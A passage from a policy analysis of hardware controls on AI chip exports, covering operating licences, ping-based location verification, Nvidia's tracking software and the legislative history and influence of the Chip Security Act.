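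Ansari sets a lower standard. He distinguishes between commercial firms, well-funded groups and states, and argues that for the first two, circumvention only has to cost more than compliance. A state could defeat the protection on a single chip in a specialised laboratory, but could hardly do so on thousands. For states, he would accept protection that can be defeated as long as the attack leaves evidence, as nuclear inspectors do.

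Despite their apparent disagreement, Rohlf and Ansari both say that the cost of an attack should rise with every chip. The price of smuggled chips suggests how high that cost must be. Buyers in China usually paid a markup of 30 percent, or about $9,000 on a $30,000 chip, and in the Malaysian case they paid about $20,000 extra. An added cost of a few thousand dollars a chip might therefore deter very few of them.

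*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip to make attacks harder. Each block checks for its own licence and controls an essential operation, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks the space for each block is too tight once designers add defences against physical attacks. But even if each block needed five times as many transistors, the total would stay below 2.5 percent, so the objection affects how much of the chip the blocks would take up more than whether the approach could work.

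Chips also need protection before they leave the factory. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined how a buyer could be sure that nobody had altered a chip during design or production. They found no single technique sufficient and recommended several layers of defence. Withers also co-wrote the CNAS report, which largely left this problem to later work.

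*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an August 2024 workshop where researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed many of these questions. Gabriel Kulp, who had led the RAND paper, was a fellow at RAND, but the report presents his views as his own. It covers attestation of AI training, checks on how many chips are connected, location verification and licensing. It calls for more research on resisting well-funded attackers, possibly including states, and on costs, privacy and the variety of chips and networks in use.

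The workshop report is also relevant to CNAS's promise of export access. O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing existing controls, and would probably keep other defences anyway. They consider it more realistic that the hardware could help more countries avoid new controls. That would still be worth a lot to Nvidia if the US government were considering restricting sales to Malaysia, for example.

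Rohlf's last objection, which has no technical answer, is that an adversary can use any capable chip that lacks the mechanism. China is building its own chip industry. The CNAS authors reply that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips and could jointly require the mechanism. This would cover new chips as long as those countries keep their lead. It would not affect the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips probably in China already, because their owners have no reason to install an update that could disable the chips.

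### Nvidia, Beijing and the kill switch

The dispute became public in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and claimed that American AI experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions in the company's chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered in a blog post that the chips had no such functions, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. Before the summons, Representative Bill Foster had announced plans for a bill to stop chips exported without a license from starting up.

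Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues that the company's chips should never have backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It says a built-in way to disable chips would create a single point of failure and "be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it made users distrust the systems that were supposed to protect them. Nvidia accepts functions such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls them.

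The comparison only partly fits the CNAS proposal. Aarne, Fist and Withers reject secret monitoring and insecure back doors, and an operating licence need not give the government access to anyone's data. Owners would know about the licence when they bought the chip. Many of Nvidia's examples of vulnerable equipment, such as medical scanners and game consoles, would fall outside a rule that mainly covered data-centre chips. Nvidia has also limited its customers before, as Petrie points out, by adding restrictions on cryptocurrency mining in 2021.

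But Nvidia is right that an operating licence, whatever it is called, lets somebody other than the owner stop the chip, and right about the single point of failure. Petrie warns that a thief with the regulator's keys could issue unlimited licences, and that destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. He recommends distributed backups, separate keys for different batches and a rule that several parties must approve each use of a key. These precautions would reduce the danger considerably, but a data centre that depended on weekly licences could still fail in a new way. RAND's version, which slows the chip, would be little better for a customer left with 1 percent of its computing power.

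Nvidia had a commercial reason to speak so firmly, since it was trying to keep selling to China while Beijing questioned its products, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. Beijing's response is evidence that controls may deter buyers, because the mere suspicion of a remote shutdown function caused trouble for a chip that, according to Nvidia, had none. The response also weakens CNAS's offer to industry, since permission to sell licensed chips to lower-risk Chinese customers is of little use if their government tells them not to buy. Buyers elsewhere have fewer alternatives while American chips are so much faster, but the risk of losing those buyers will grow as Chinese chips improve.

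### From smuggling to wider control of computing

Controls that can disable a smuggled chip can also disable chips for other reasons, which the CNAS authors present as an advantage. They suggest that the same hardware could later enforce international agreements or regulations on how developers train and use large AI models. They add that the government could require the features without using them immediately, because having them in place would let it respond quickly to new threats.

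Later research has moved further in that direction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate processor in a tamper-proof casing that could enforce changing rules about an AI chip's use. The owner alone or a group of states might set the rules. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine how such chips could help with international security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the CNAS report in a plan for chip-producing states to make an agreement that could require remote enforcement on the most advanced chips.

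The CNAS report clearly helped start a line of research. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, which announces philanthropic funding for the subject, cites the report alongside RAND's paper. But a small group did much of this work. Petrie designed two of the licensing schemes, co-wrote the workshop report and worked with Aarne, so the papers' agreement supports the idea less than their number suggests.

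Ansari warns that governments could use the mechanisms for surveillance or to suppress research they dislike, and that large AI companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors. Countries that import chips would depend on the goodwill of those that make them, above all the United States. Nuclear inspectors work with the consent of the states they inspect and cannot switch off a reactor from abroad, but a chip regulator could stop a foreign data centre by withholding licences. Ansari thinks better engineering alone cannot resolve these political conflicts.

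Supporters of the mechanisms have some good replies. Data-centre AI chips make up a tiny share of all chips, so a rule limited to them would not affect ordinary computers. Attestation can prove a single fact without revealing a user's code or data, which is less intrusive than an inspector reading files. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would make it harder for one government to abuse the power, although nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

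None of these safeguards is a fixed property of the hardware. A government could extend the rule to more chips, demand more information as a condition of renewal or change who holds the keys. The law would have to limit the controls to stopping smugglers and let owners appeal when a regulator refuses a licence. The CNAS recommendations cover standards, incentives and testing in some detail but do not include such a limit.

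## Checking where an exported chip is

Location verification is a milder use of a chip's security features than an operating licence, because it can show that a chip is somewhere it shouldn't be but cannot stop it from working. In the December 2024 CNAS paper, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri said chip firms could introduce it immediately, but that more ambitious mechanisms needed research first. Grunewald and Fist made it one of their six recommendations in June 2025.

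The method predates CNAS's work on it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne published through IAPS in May 2024, compared several ways of locating chips and found one based on network delay both feasible and fairly cheap. CNAS mainly added a plan for getting chip firms to adopt it.

### How a ping limits a chip's distance

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a short message, or ping. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server checks the signature to verify which chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took. Each ping has to contain a new random number. Otherwise the owner could have the chip sign replies in advance and store them on another computer near the server.

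Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time.

Suppose a server in Singapore pings a chip in Malaysia and gets the reply after 15 ms. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip can be at most 15 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,500 km away. It therefore can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,200 km from Singapore, or in Hainan, China's southern island province, which is almost 2,000 km away. A few reefs that China occupies in the South China Sea are within range, but a data centre there is unlikely. This is precise enough for export controls, and it protects the owner's privacy because it doesn't reveal whether the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Bangkok.

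Real networks are slower than this calculation assumes. Cables don't run straight, messages wait at routers, and the chip needs time to sign. Each delay makes the chip look farther away than it is. A chip 300 km from Singapore could answer in 3 ms over a straight, empty cable. If the network adds 20 ms, the reply takes 23 ms and shows only that the chip is within 2,300 km, a circle that reaches southern China, so an honest owner fails the check. The server can try again, because one fast reply is enough to clear the chip, even after many slow ones.

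A smuggler cannot shorten the delay to make a chip seem closer than it is. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a ping between them takes at least 26 ms to go there and back over fibre. A relay in Malaysia would not help, because it does not have the chip's key and would have to forward the ping to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply.

The limit of 200 km per ms applies to ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per ms, so a chip could be up to 2,250 km away and still reply within 15 ms, which is just far enough to reach the mainland. A smuggler would need a radio link across most of the South China Sea, which seems unlikely for a shell company. A cautious regulator could rule this out by accepting only replies that arrive within 13 ms.

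### Where to put the servers

The check is most useful when a chip in its declared location can reply well within the time limit. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri give the example of a server in Australia checking chips in Indonesia, which lies between Australia and China. The table compares three possible server locations for checking chips in Jakarta, using straight-line distances and the speed of signals in fibre.

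| Server in | Distance to Jakarta | Distance to Hainan | Fastest possible reply | Slowest reply that rules out China | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | Near zero | 2,700 km | Under 1 ms | 27 ms | About 27 ms |
| Darwin | 2,700 km | 4,100 km | 27 ms | 41 ms | 14 ms |
| Singapore | 900 km | 2,000 km | 9 ms | 20 ms | 11 ms |

A server in the same city gives the chip the most time to spare. If the server has to be abroad, it works better on the far side of the chip from China than between the chip and China. For example, a server in Darwin would leave a chip in Jakarta slightly more time to spare than a server in Singapore would, even though Darwin is three times as far away. But longer routes also add more delay, so this small advantage could easily disappear in practice.

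The method may not work at all near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 ms to show that a chip is outside China, and the chip could take that long just to sign the reply. Taipei, less than 200 km from the mainland coast, has almost the same problem. IAPS researchers had put both Vietnam and Taiwan among the most likely countries for re-export to China. Chips there would still need inspections or some other check.

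### Stealing the key

The calculation also assumes that the secret key stays in the chip. An owner who extracted the key could put it on a computer in Malaysia, which would answer promptly while the chip was used in China. The H100's weak defences against physical attack make this a real risk.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable traits of its hardware, so that a stolen key alone would not be enough to impersonate it. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised previously measured chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. A larger trial would have to show that the method can distinguish many thousands of chips and that a smuggler cannot imitate a fingerprint.

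Stealing keys would still take a smuggler time and money. Each chip has its own key, so the buyer of 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would have needed 2,400 keys. Whether that would deter anyone depends on how the cost per chip, which nobody has published, compares with the roughly $20,000 above the normal price that this buyer was willing to pay.

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri also describe a stricter version, in which the chip itself times the exchange and slows down if it cannot prove that it is outside a forbidden region. This would need much stronger protection against tampering, because defeating the check would let the owner run the chip at full speed. In the version that Grunewald and Fist recommend, the server does the timing and the chip keeps working whatever the result.

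### From a missed check to an investigation

Under the June 2025 proposal, chip designers would add location verification to controlled chips through a firmware update and set up landmark servers outside China. Owners would verify their chips' location within a month of shipment and regularly after that. The designer would keep a list of chips and buyers. If a notable batch went missing, the designer would investigate and inform BIS. Owners would choose when to respond to location checks, and the designer would receive no other data from the chips. But BIS or the designer could make regular responses a condition of importing chips.

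The Malaysian shell company kept its chips in a data centre for some weeks, so they might have passed their first check. They would have failed the next one, because chips in Shenzhen could not have responded fast enough, and would not have responded at all if the new owner had kept them offline. BIS would have learned within weeks that 2,400 chips were missing, without relying on a tip or a second visit.

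A missing reply is weaker evidence that a chip has been moved than a slow reply, because chips break and an honest owner may disconnect a cluster for security reasons. One chip failing to reply therefore means very little, but if 2,400 chips from a single order fail to reply, there is good reason to send an inspector.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler who diverted a shipment on the way would go unnoticed until the deadline for the first check.

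### How CNAS hoped to get firms to adopt it

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri suggested that the Commerce Department use export licences to encourage location verification, rather than asking for a law to require it. Sellers already needed a licence to ship AI chips to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and their applications carried a presumption of approval. Under the proposal, the department would keep that presumption for chips with secure location verification and presume denial for chips without it.

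This is closer to a threat than a reward, since a firm that added the feature would only keep the access it already had. It is also more practical than the promise of future market access in the January 2024 on-chip governance report, because firms would not have to spend years developing new hardware first.

The results could also guide later export policy. If chips sold to one country kept disappearing, the United States could restrict that country, or particular companies in it, without restricting its neighbours. Without such information, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri expect controls to spread to every country that officials suspect.

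They wanted public bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund research on features that were further off. One of these features would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed. A buyer in Vietnam could then run ordinary AI services but could not link thousands of chips to train a frontier model. They also asked NIST to extend its hardware security standards to data-centre AI chips. They did not commit to particular designs, and said some of the mechanisms they favoured might prove ineffective or even harmful.

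### Inspections, sworn statements and other checks

The Chip Security Act, the main bill on the subject, would as drafted let companies choose between inspections, statements from the company and pings. Officials have also considered other methods, and each has its own weakness:

| Method | Cost | Reliability | How a smuggler could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | Very low | Depends on the signer's honesty | Sign a false statement |
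| Site inspection | High, since it takes staff and travel | Good on the day of the visit | Use copied serial numbers or dummy servers, or move the chips afterwards |
| Video inspection | Lower than a visit | Depends on who controls the camera | Stage the scene or create footage with AI |
| GPS | Not compared here | Poor, because walls block the signal | Broadcast false satellite signals |
| Ping | Low for each check | Good where China is far enough away | Extract the chip's key |

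Sworn statements are the weakest of these checks against a professional smuggler. Someone who has set up a shell company and mislabelled servers as tea will readily sign a false form. A false statement could give prosecutors another charge, but that helps only if they can reach the signer.

An inspector can find that a building is empty or that a customer doesn't exist, which a ping would not reveal. But inspections are slow. Pinging 2,400 chips every month would produce 28,800 automatic checks a year, more than 15 times the number of end-use checks that BIS completed worldwide in fiscal 2025 for all controlled goods.

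Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, published the most thorough comparison of ways to check a chip's location, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that they looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods that infer a location from the networks a chip connects to were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

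The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, which strongly supports using pings as the routine check. But nobody can tell from a simulation how smugglers will respond, and Feldgoise said nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the checks would deter. If extracting keys became cheap, pings would catch few professional smugglers, however much was spent on them.

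Feldgoise called pings the most viable option but said they had serious limitations, and he would reserve inspections for following up on suspicious results. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets the four criteria. This is stricter than the bill as drafted, because a company's own statement would not qualify without other evidence to support it.

### What the servers would cost

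IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and Fist, Burga and Chilukuri repeated the figure. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate that covering the world's main data centres would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By that estimate, the 2024 figure is too low for a worldwide system.

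Even the higher estimate, $12.5 million, is small for this industry. It would buy about 417 H100s at $30,000 each, less than a fifth of the Malaysian order. Using existing cloud servers could reduce the cost, since a demonstration on H100 chips used Google's cloud servers. Neither estimate appears to include the cost of investigators to follow up on missing chips, and BIS already has too few.

### Whether chip firms can do it

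The demonstration on H100s shows that the basic exchange works on a chip that smugglers want. The prototypes do not show how often honest owners would fail the check across thousands of different networks, or how well the system would resist an owner determined to cheat. Supporters of the bill nonetheless tend to treat the prototypes as settling the matter.

Industry groups have opposed a tracking requirement since at least July 2025, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the provisions "burdensome" and wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

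Nvidia belongs to the association, but that November Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had responded to the requirements in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports on the interview and adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm it.

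Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not neutral evidence. But there is other support for it, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". If the quotation is fair, Foster's account adds little to what Nvidia had already conceded. The association also represents many other companies, and Nvidia's ability to comply does not prove that every chip designer could.

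The objection to the deadline is stronger. The bill would give companies 180 days, while a major change to a chip's design usually takes two to three years. Petrie, who designed the firmware-based operating licence, replies that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary encryption key, so a firmware update would be enough. IAPS thinks the update could take as little as six months, which would leave almost no time for testing or for problems with older chips. A longer deadline or a trial with one product would address much of the industry's complaint without abandoning location checks.

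Companies also fear that foreign customers will distrust chips with an American tracking feature and turn to Huawei. The ping reveals only a rough distance, and the method needs no kill switch, but the H20 dispute suggests that this may not reassure buyers.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia introduced its own location software in December 2025. It presented the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, as a way for customers to monitor chips across their data centres. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) reported that it had no kill switch. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would work against smuggling. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence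 Platform* (2026) reported that the tool was free and generally available by May 2026.

Customers install a small program on their servers. It continuously collects basic information about the chips and servers and sends it to a cloud platform that Nvidia manages, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to judge whether chips are in their authorised locations. That would make it at least partly similar to the method CNAS proposed.

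On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the software, so that they could verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. It would also check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips, by Nvidia's count. Huang was due to testify to Congress in the week of the announcement about how Nvidia's chips had reached China, so the company had an obvious reason to look cooperative.

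The requirement is still a real concession, and it makes it hard for Nvidia to keep claiming that location checks are infeasible in general. But its reach is limited. In 2024, Nvidia shipped ten times as many H20s to China alone as the software covers worldwide. The rule is aimed at cloud companies such as Megaspeed, and it may never apply to a shell company that buys a few servers from a reseller.

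It also matters how far Nvidia trusts information from a machine that the customer controls. The CNAS method is hard to cheat because the chip signs the reply and an outside server times it. A program that only reported a location would be little more reliable than a sworn statement from the customer. Independent testers could settle the question by trying to make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

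Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It can still put pressure on customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia could also refuse to sell to a company whose chips had disappeared, which would hurt a real cloud provider far more than a shell company.

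### Chips that stay where they should be

A smuggled chip still works after it fails a location check. BIS might find the people who sold it and block their next order, but recovering chips from China would be harder. Foster has said he will propose operating licences for advanced chips in 2027 to address this.

A chip can also pass every check and still do work for a Chinese company. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but this is a weaker objection to the CNAS proposal, which requires only periodic proof that a chip is outside China.

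Renting chips is an attractive alternative to smuggling them because the customer gets the computing power without moving any hardware. Lawmakers and the Commerce Department have addressed remote access through separate measures. Nvidia has begun asking cloud providers for assurances that restricted companies will not use its chips remotely, World Journal reports, but a ping cannot show whether the providers keep that promise.

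## How Congress received the proposals

To have influenced a law, a report must have come out before it, and the report's content must match what the law requires. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove influence, because several groups often propose the same thing at about the same time. A citation by lawmakers is better evidence, although they sometimes look for a source only after making up their minds. The best evidence is an account of the report's influence from someone who worked on the law and gains nothing by sharing the credit.

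By these standards, there is a reasonable case that the four CNAS papers shaped the Chip Security Act, but almost no case that they caused two other measures they supported. The case for the Chip Security Act is based only on timing and content. No member of Congress is known to have cited any of the papers or credited CNAS with the bill.

### The path of the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every export-controlled AI chip going abroad. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version with Foster on 15 May. The House version had six other original sponsors, three from each party, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

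The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill's page on the tracking site FastDemocracy, which lists no later vote by the full House. The sponsors tried to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the NDAA versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. The Senate version included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

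Negotiators then had to merge the two versions. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to keep the Chip Security Act in the final package. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported the next day, citing people familiar with the private talks, that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed before the votes. They said the text had changed very little and the package could appear within days. The Chip Security Act was likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the package.

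Scott cleared two other chip bills at the same time. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Neither bill matches a main recommendation in the four papers. The AI Overwatch Act conflicts with the argument of the January 2024 report, which presented secure chips as a way to rely less on broad bans.

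Three of the four CNAS papers came out before the Chip Security Act was introduced, including the December 2024 paper that recommended location verification. The fourth came out in June 2025, a month after the bill. The influence of Open Philanthropy's grants is harder to judge because the December 2024 paper is the one that credits other funders. However, IAPS, which Open Philanthropy also funds, had published its study of the ping method in May 2024.

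### What the bill has in common with the papers

The text of the Chip Security Act changed a lot between May 2025 and June 2026. House drafters rewrote it in July 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025). Huizenga then offered a longer version as an amendment to the House's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

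| Subject | CNAS proposal | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's version, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Pings, with easier export licences for chips that support them | Required within 180 days, method left open | Pings, audits, attestations or another reliable method, within a year |
| Record of exported chips | A chip registry | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Inspections | At random | Not specified | "Periodic" |
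| Reports to BIS | Owners report moves of more than 100 chips | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
| Controls on how a chip works | Operating licences and verification of computing | Commerce must study both kinds of control | No explicit study of either |
| Easier exports in return | Better market access for secure chips | Commerce may recommend it | Commerce may recommend it |

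The closest match in wording appeared in July 2025, when the House draft added "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server" as one option for verifying a chip's location. Cotton's bill had not specified a method. Grunewald and Fist had recommended this one, including the landmark servers, five weeks before the House draft. Their paper came too late to inspire the bill, but it could have influenced this clause. The drafters could equally have taken the idea from the IAPS study or the December 2024 paper, so the wording is better evidence that this line of research influenced the draft than that any one paper did.

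Both versions would also allow Commerce to record the location and current user of each exported chip and to require companies to supply the information. This is nearly the same as the registry that Fist and Grunewald proposed in October 2023, except that Commerce would not have to create it.

The ideas most specific to the January 2024 report fared worse. Cotton's bill required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, including operating licences. House drafters removed both in July 2025 and added a clause saying that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that limits where a chip can run. The clause does not forbid Commerce to require such features, but the department would have to use other powers.

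The July draft also suggested faster licence processing for chips with improved security features, much like the incentive in the December 2024 paper. By June 2026, only a general instruction to develop "incentives" remained. Some other changes brought the bill closer to CNAS's proposals. It now covers only data centre chips, and it does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. Grunewald and Fist had wanted a firmware update for the same chips.

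Huizenga's version addresses part of the industry's complaint about the original 180-day deadline by giving Commerce a year to issue the final rule. Commerce would report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days and propose a rule within 270. It could also require different mechanisms in different regions, such as pings in Malaysia and audits in Britain. Because Commerce would choose the mechanism, a seller could not simply pick the cheapest one.

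The attestations would have to come from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that the Commerce Department considers reliable. Under the text, the American company is also expected to keep secure control of the chips until it disposes of them. The shell company in the Malaysian case would have had difficulty meeting these conditions.

The audits are weaker than the inspections CNAS wanted. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a data centre could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise but is right, because a smuggler who knew the date could bring in dummy servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro case.

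### Who cited the research

None of the three versions of the bill names a think tank, but bills rarely do. Hearings and sponsors' statements are more likely to mention one, though the sponsors mostly relied on newspapers, prosecutions and their own committees.

Huizenga opened a hearing in February 2026 by citing a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). Citizen Portal's *Committee opening highlights alleged AI chip smuggling to China* (2026), an automated summary of the speech, adds that he cited the Financial Times' figure of more than $1 billion of chips in three months. CNAS had published an estimate of the smuggling eight months earlier, based on a simulation, but Huizenga apparently preferred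 the Financial Times' figure, which was based on sales contracts.

Witnesses at recent hearings on AI and chips came from several institutions other than CNAS. They included McGuire (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations and Pottinger (*Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026), who chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026) draws on Finer's time as deputy national security adviser. Feith (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026) testified for the Hudson Institute. No testimony by CNAS staff about the four papers has been found.

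Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, came close to citing research in a July 2026 letter, saying that "outside experts" had raised a loophole that BIS had failed to close (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). She may have meant almost anyone who studies export controls. A footnote or private briefing may also cite CNAS, so the lack of a known citation is only weak evidence that CNAS had no influence.

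The CNAS research has two indirect links to the House bill. Before the bill appeared, Foster told Reuters that he would propose both tracking and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, an article about his plan, cites Fist's view that pings could show which country a chip is in. Fist was therefore part of the public discussion of the plan, although his main job was then at the Institute for Progress. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also campaigns for the bill using a figure of 140,000 smuggled chips, the same as the CNAS median, which could bring the research to lawmakers who never read the original.

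### The whistleblower bill

On 10 April 2025, senators introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, under which BIS would reward people who report export violations. The Senate passed an amended version by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also passed a whistleblower bill of the same name that year, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. But the bill was not among the three that Scott cleared for the defence package, and FastDemocracy lists no vote by the full House.

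The bill's content almost exactly matches one of CNAS's six recommendations of June 2025, but senators had proposed the bill two months earlier. Grunewald and Fist's endorsement of the idea may have helped the bill over the following eleven months, though no participant has said so.

The paper's influence would be easier to trace through the ideas it added. Grunewald and Fist wanted private citizens to be able to sue violators, and suggested American visas for some foreign informants. If either had entered the bill after June 2025, that would be fairly good evidence of influence, but the Select Committee's summary of the House bill mentions only a reward programme.

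### Money for BIS

Congress increased the BIS budget by much less than CNAS wanted. The budget rose by $44 million between 2024 and 2026, 36 percent of the $122 million increase that Grunewald and Fist supported.

The White House had requested that increase before their paper was published, so here too it appeared too late to have prompted the request. At most, the paper gave appropriators another reason to approve some of the money.

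According to the automated summary of his February 2026 speech, Huizenga said that the House had supported the administration's request while the Senate had approved an increase of 23 percent. The final budget is 23 percent above the 2024 level, so the Senate's position seems to have prevailed. The summary also gives the requested increase as 77 percent, but the formal request of $303 million was 59 percent above the 2024 budget.

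The Chip Security Act would give BIS more work without funding it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time staff to write the rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. They would cost about $240,000 each a year, or $12 million by 2031, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Otherwise BIS would have to reassign ten of its existing staff, and it already has too few investigators.

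### The case against tracking

A former congressional aide told Reuters that Nvidia was the biggest opponent of the Chip Security Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, opposed all three bills in the defence package, arguing that they could hurt American competitiveness and complicate export policy.

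Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that the bills, and a tracking rule in particular, would discourage export deals and send customers to Chinese suppliers. The article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, notes that the bills could also hurt Nvidia's competitor AMD, and Microsoft and OpenAI, which want to build data centres abroad.

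The risk is real, and Huizenga's version of the bill partly addresses it. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and went against national security. It would also have to show that its other powers had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips, and give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed figures. Those conditions are strict enough that companies probably cannot count on a waiver.

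Trade associations also wanted someone to prove the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without first deploying it. The reply is fair, but it doesn't rule out a smaller trial.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill's new mandate on companies to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which a private mandate counts as large. That estimate covers only the duty to give Commerce information when it asks. It excludes the security mechanisms themselves, because licence conditions do not count as mandates under the relevant law, so it does not address the industry's complaint about the cost of tracking.

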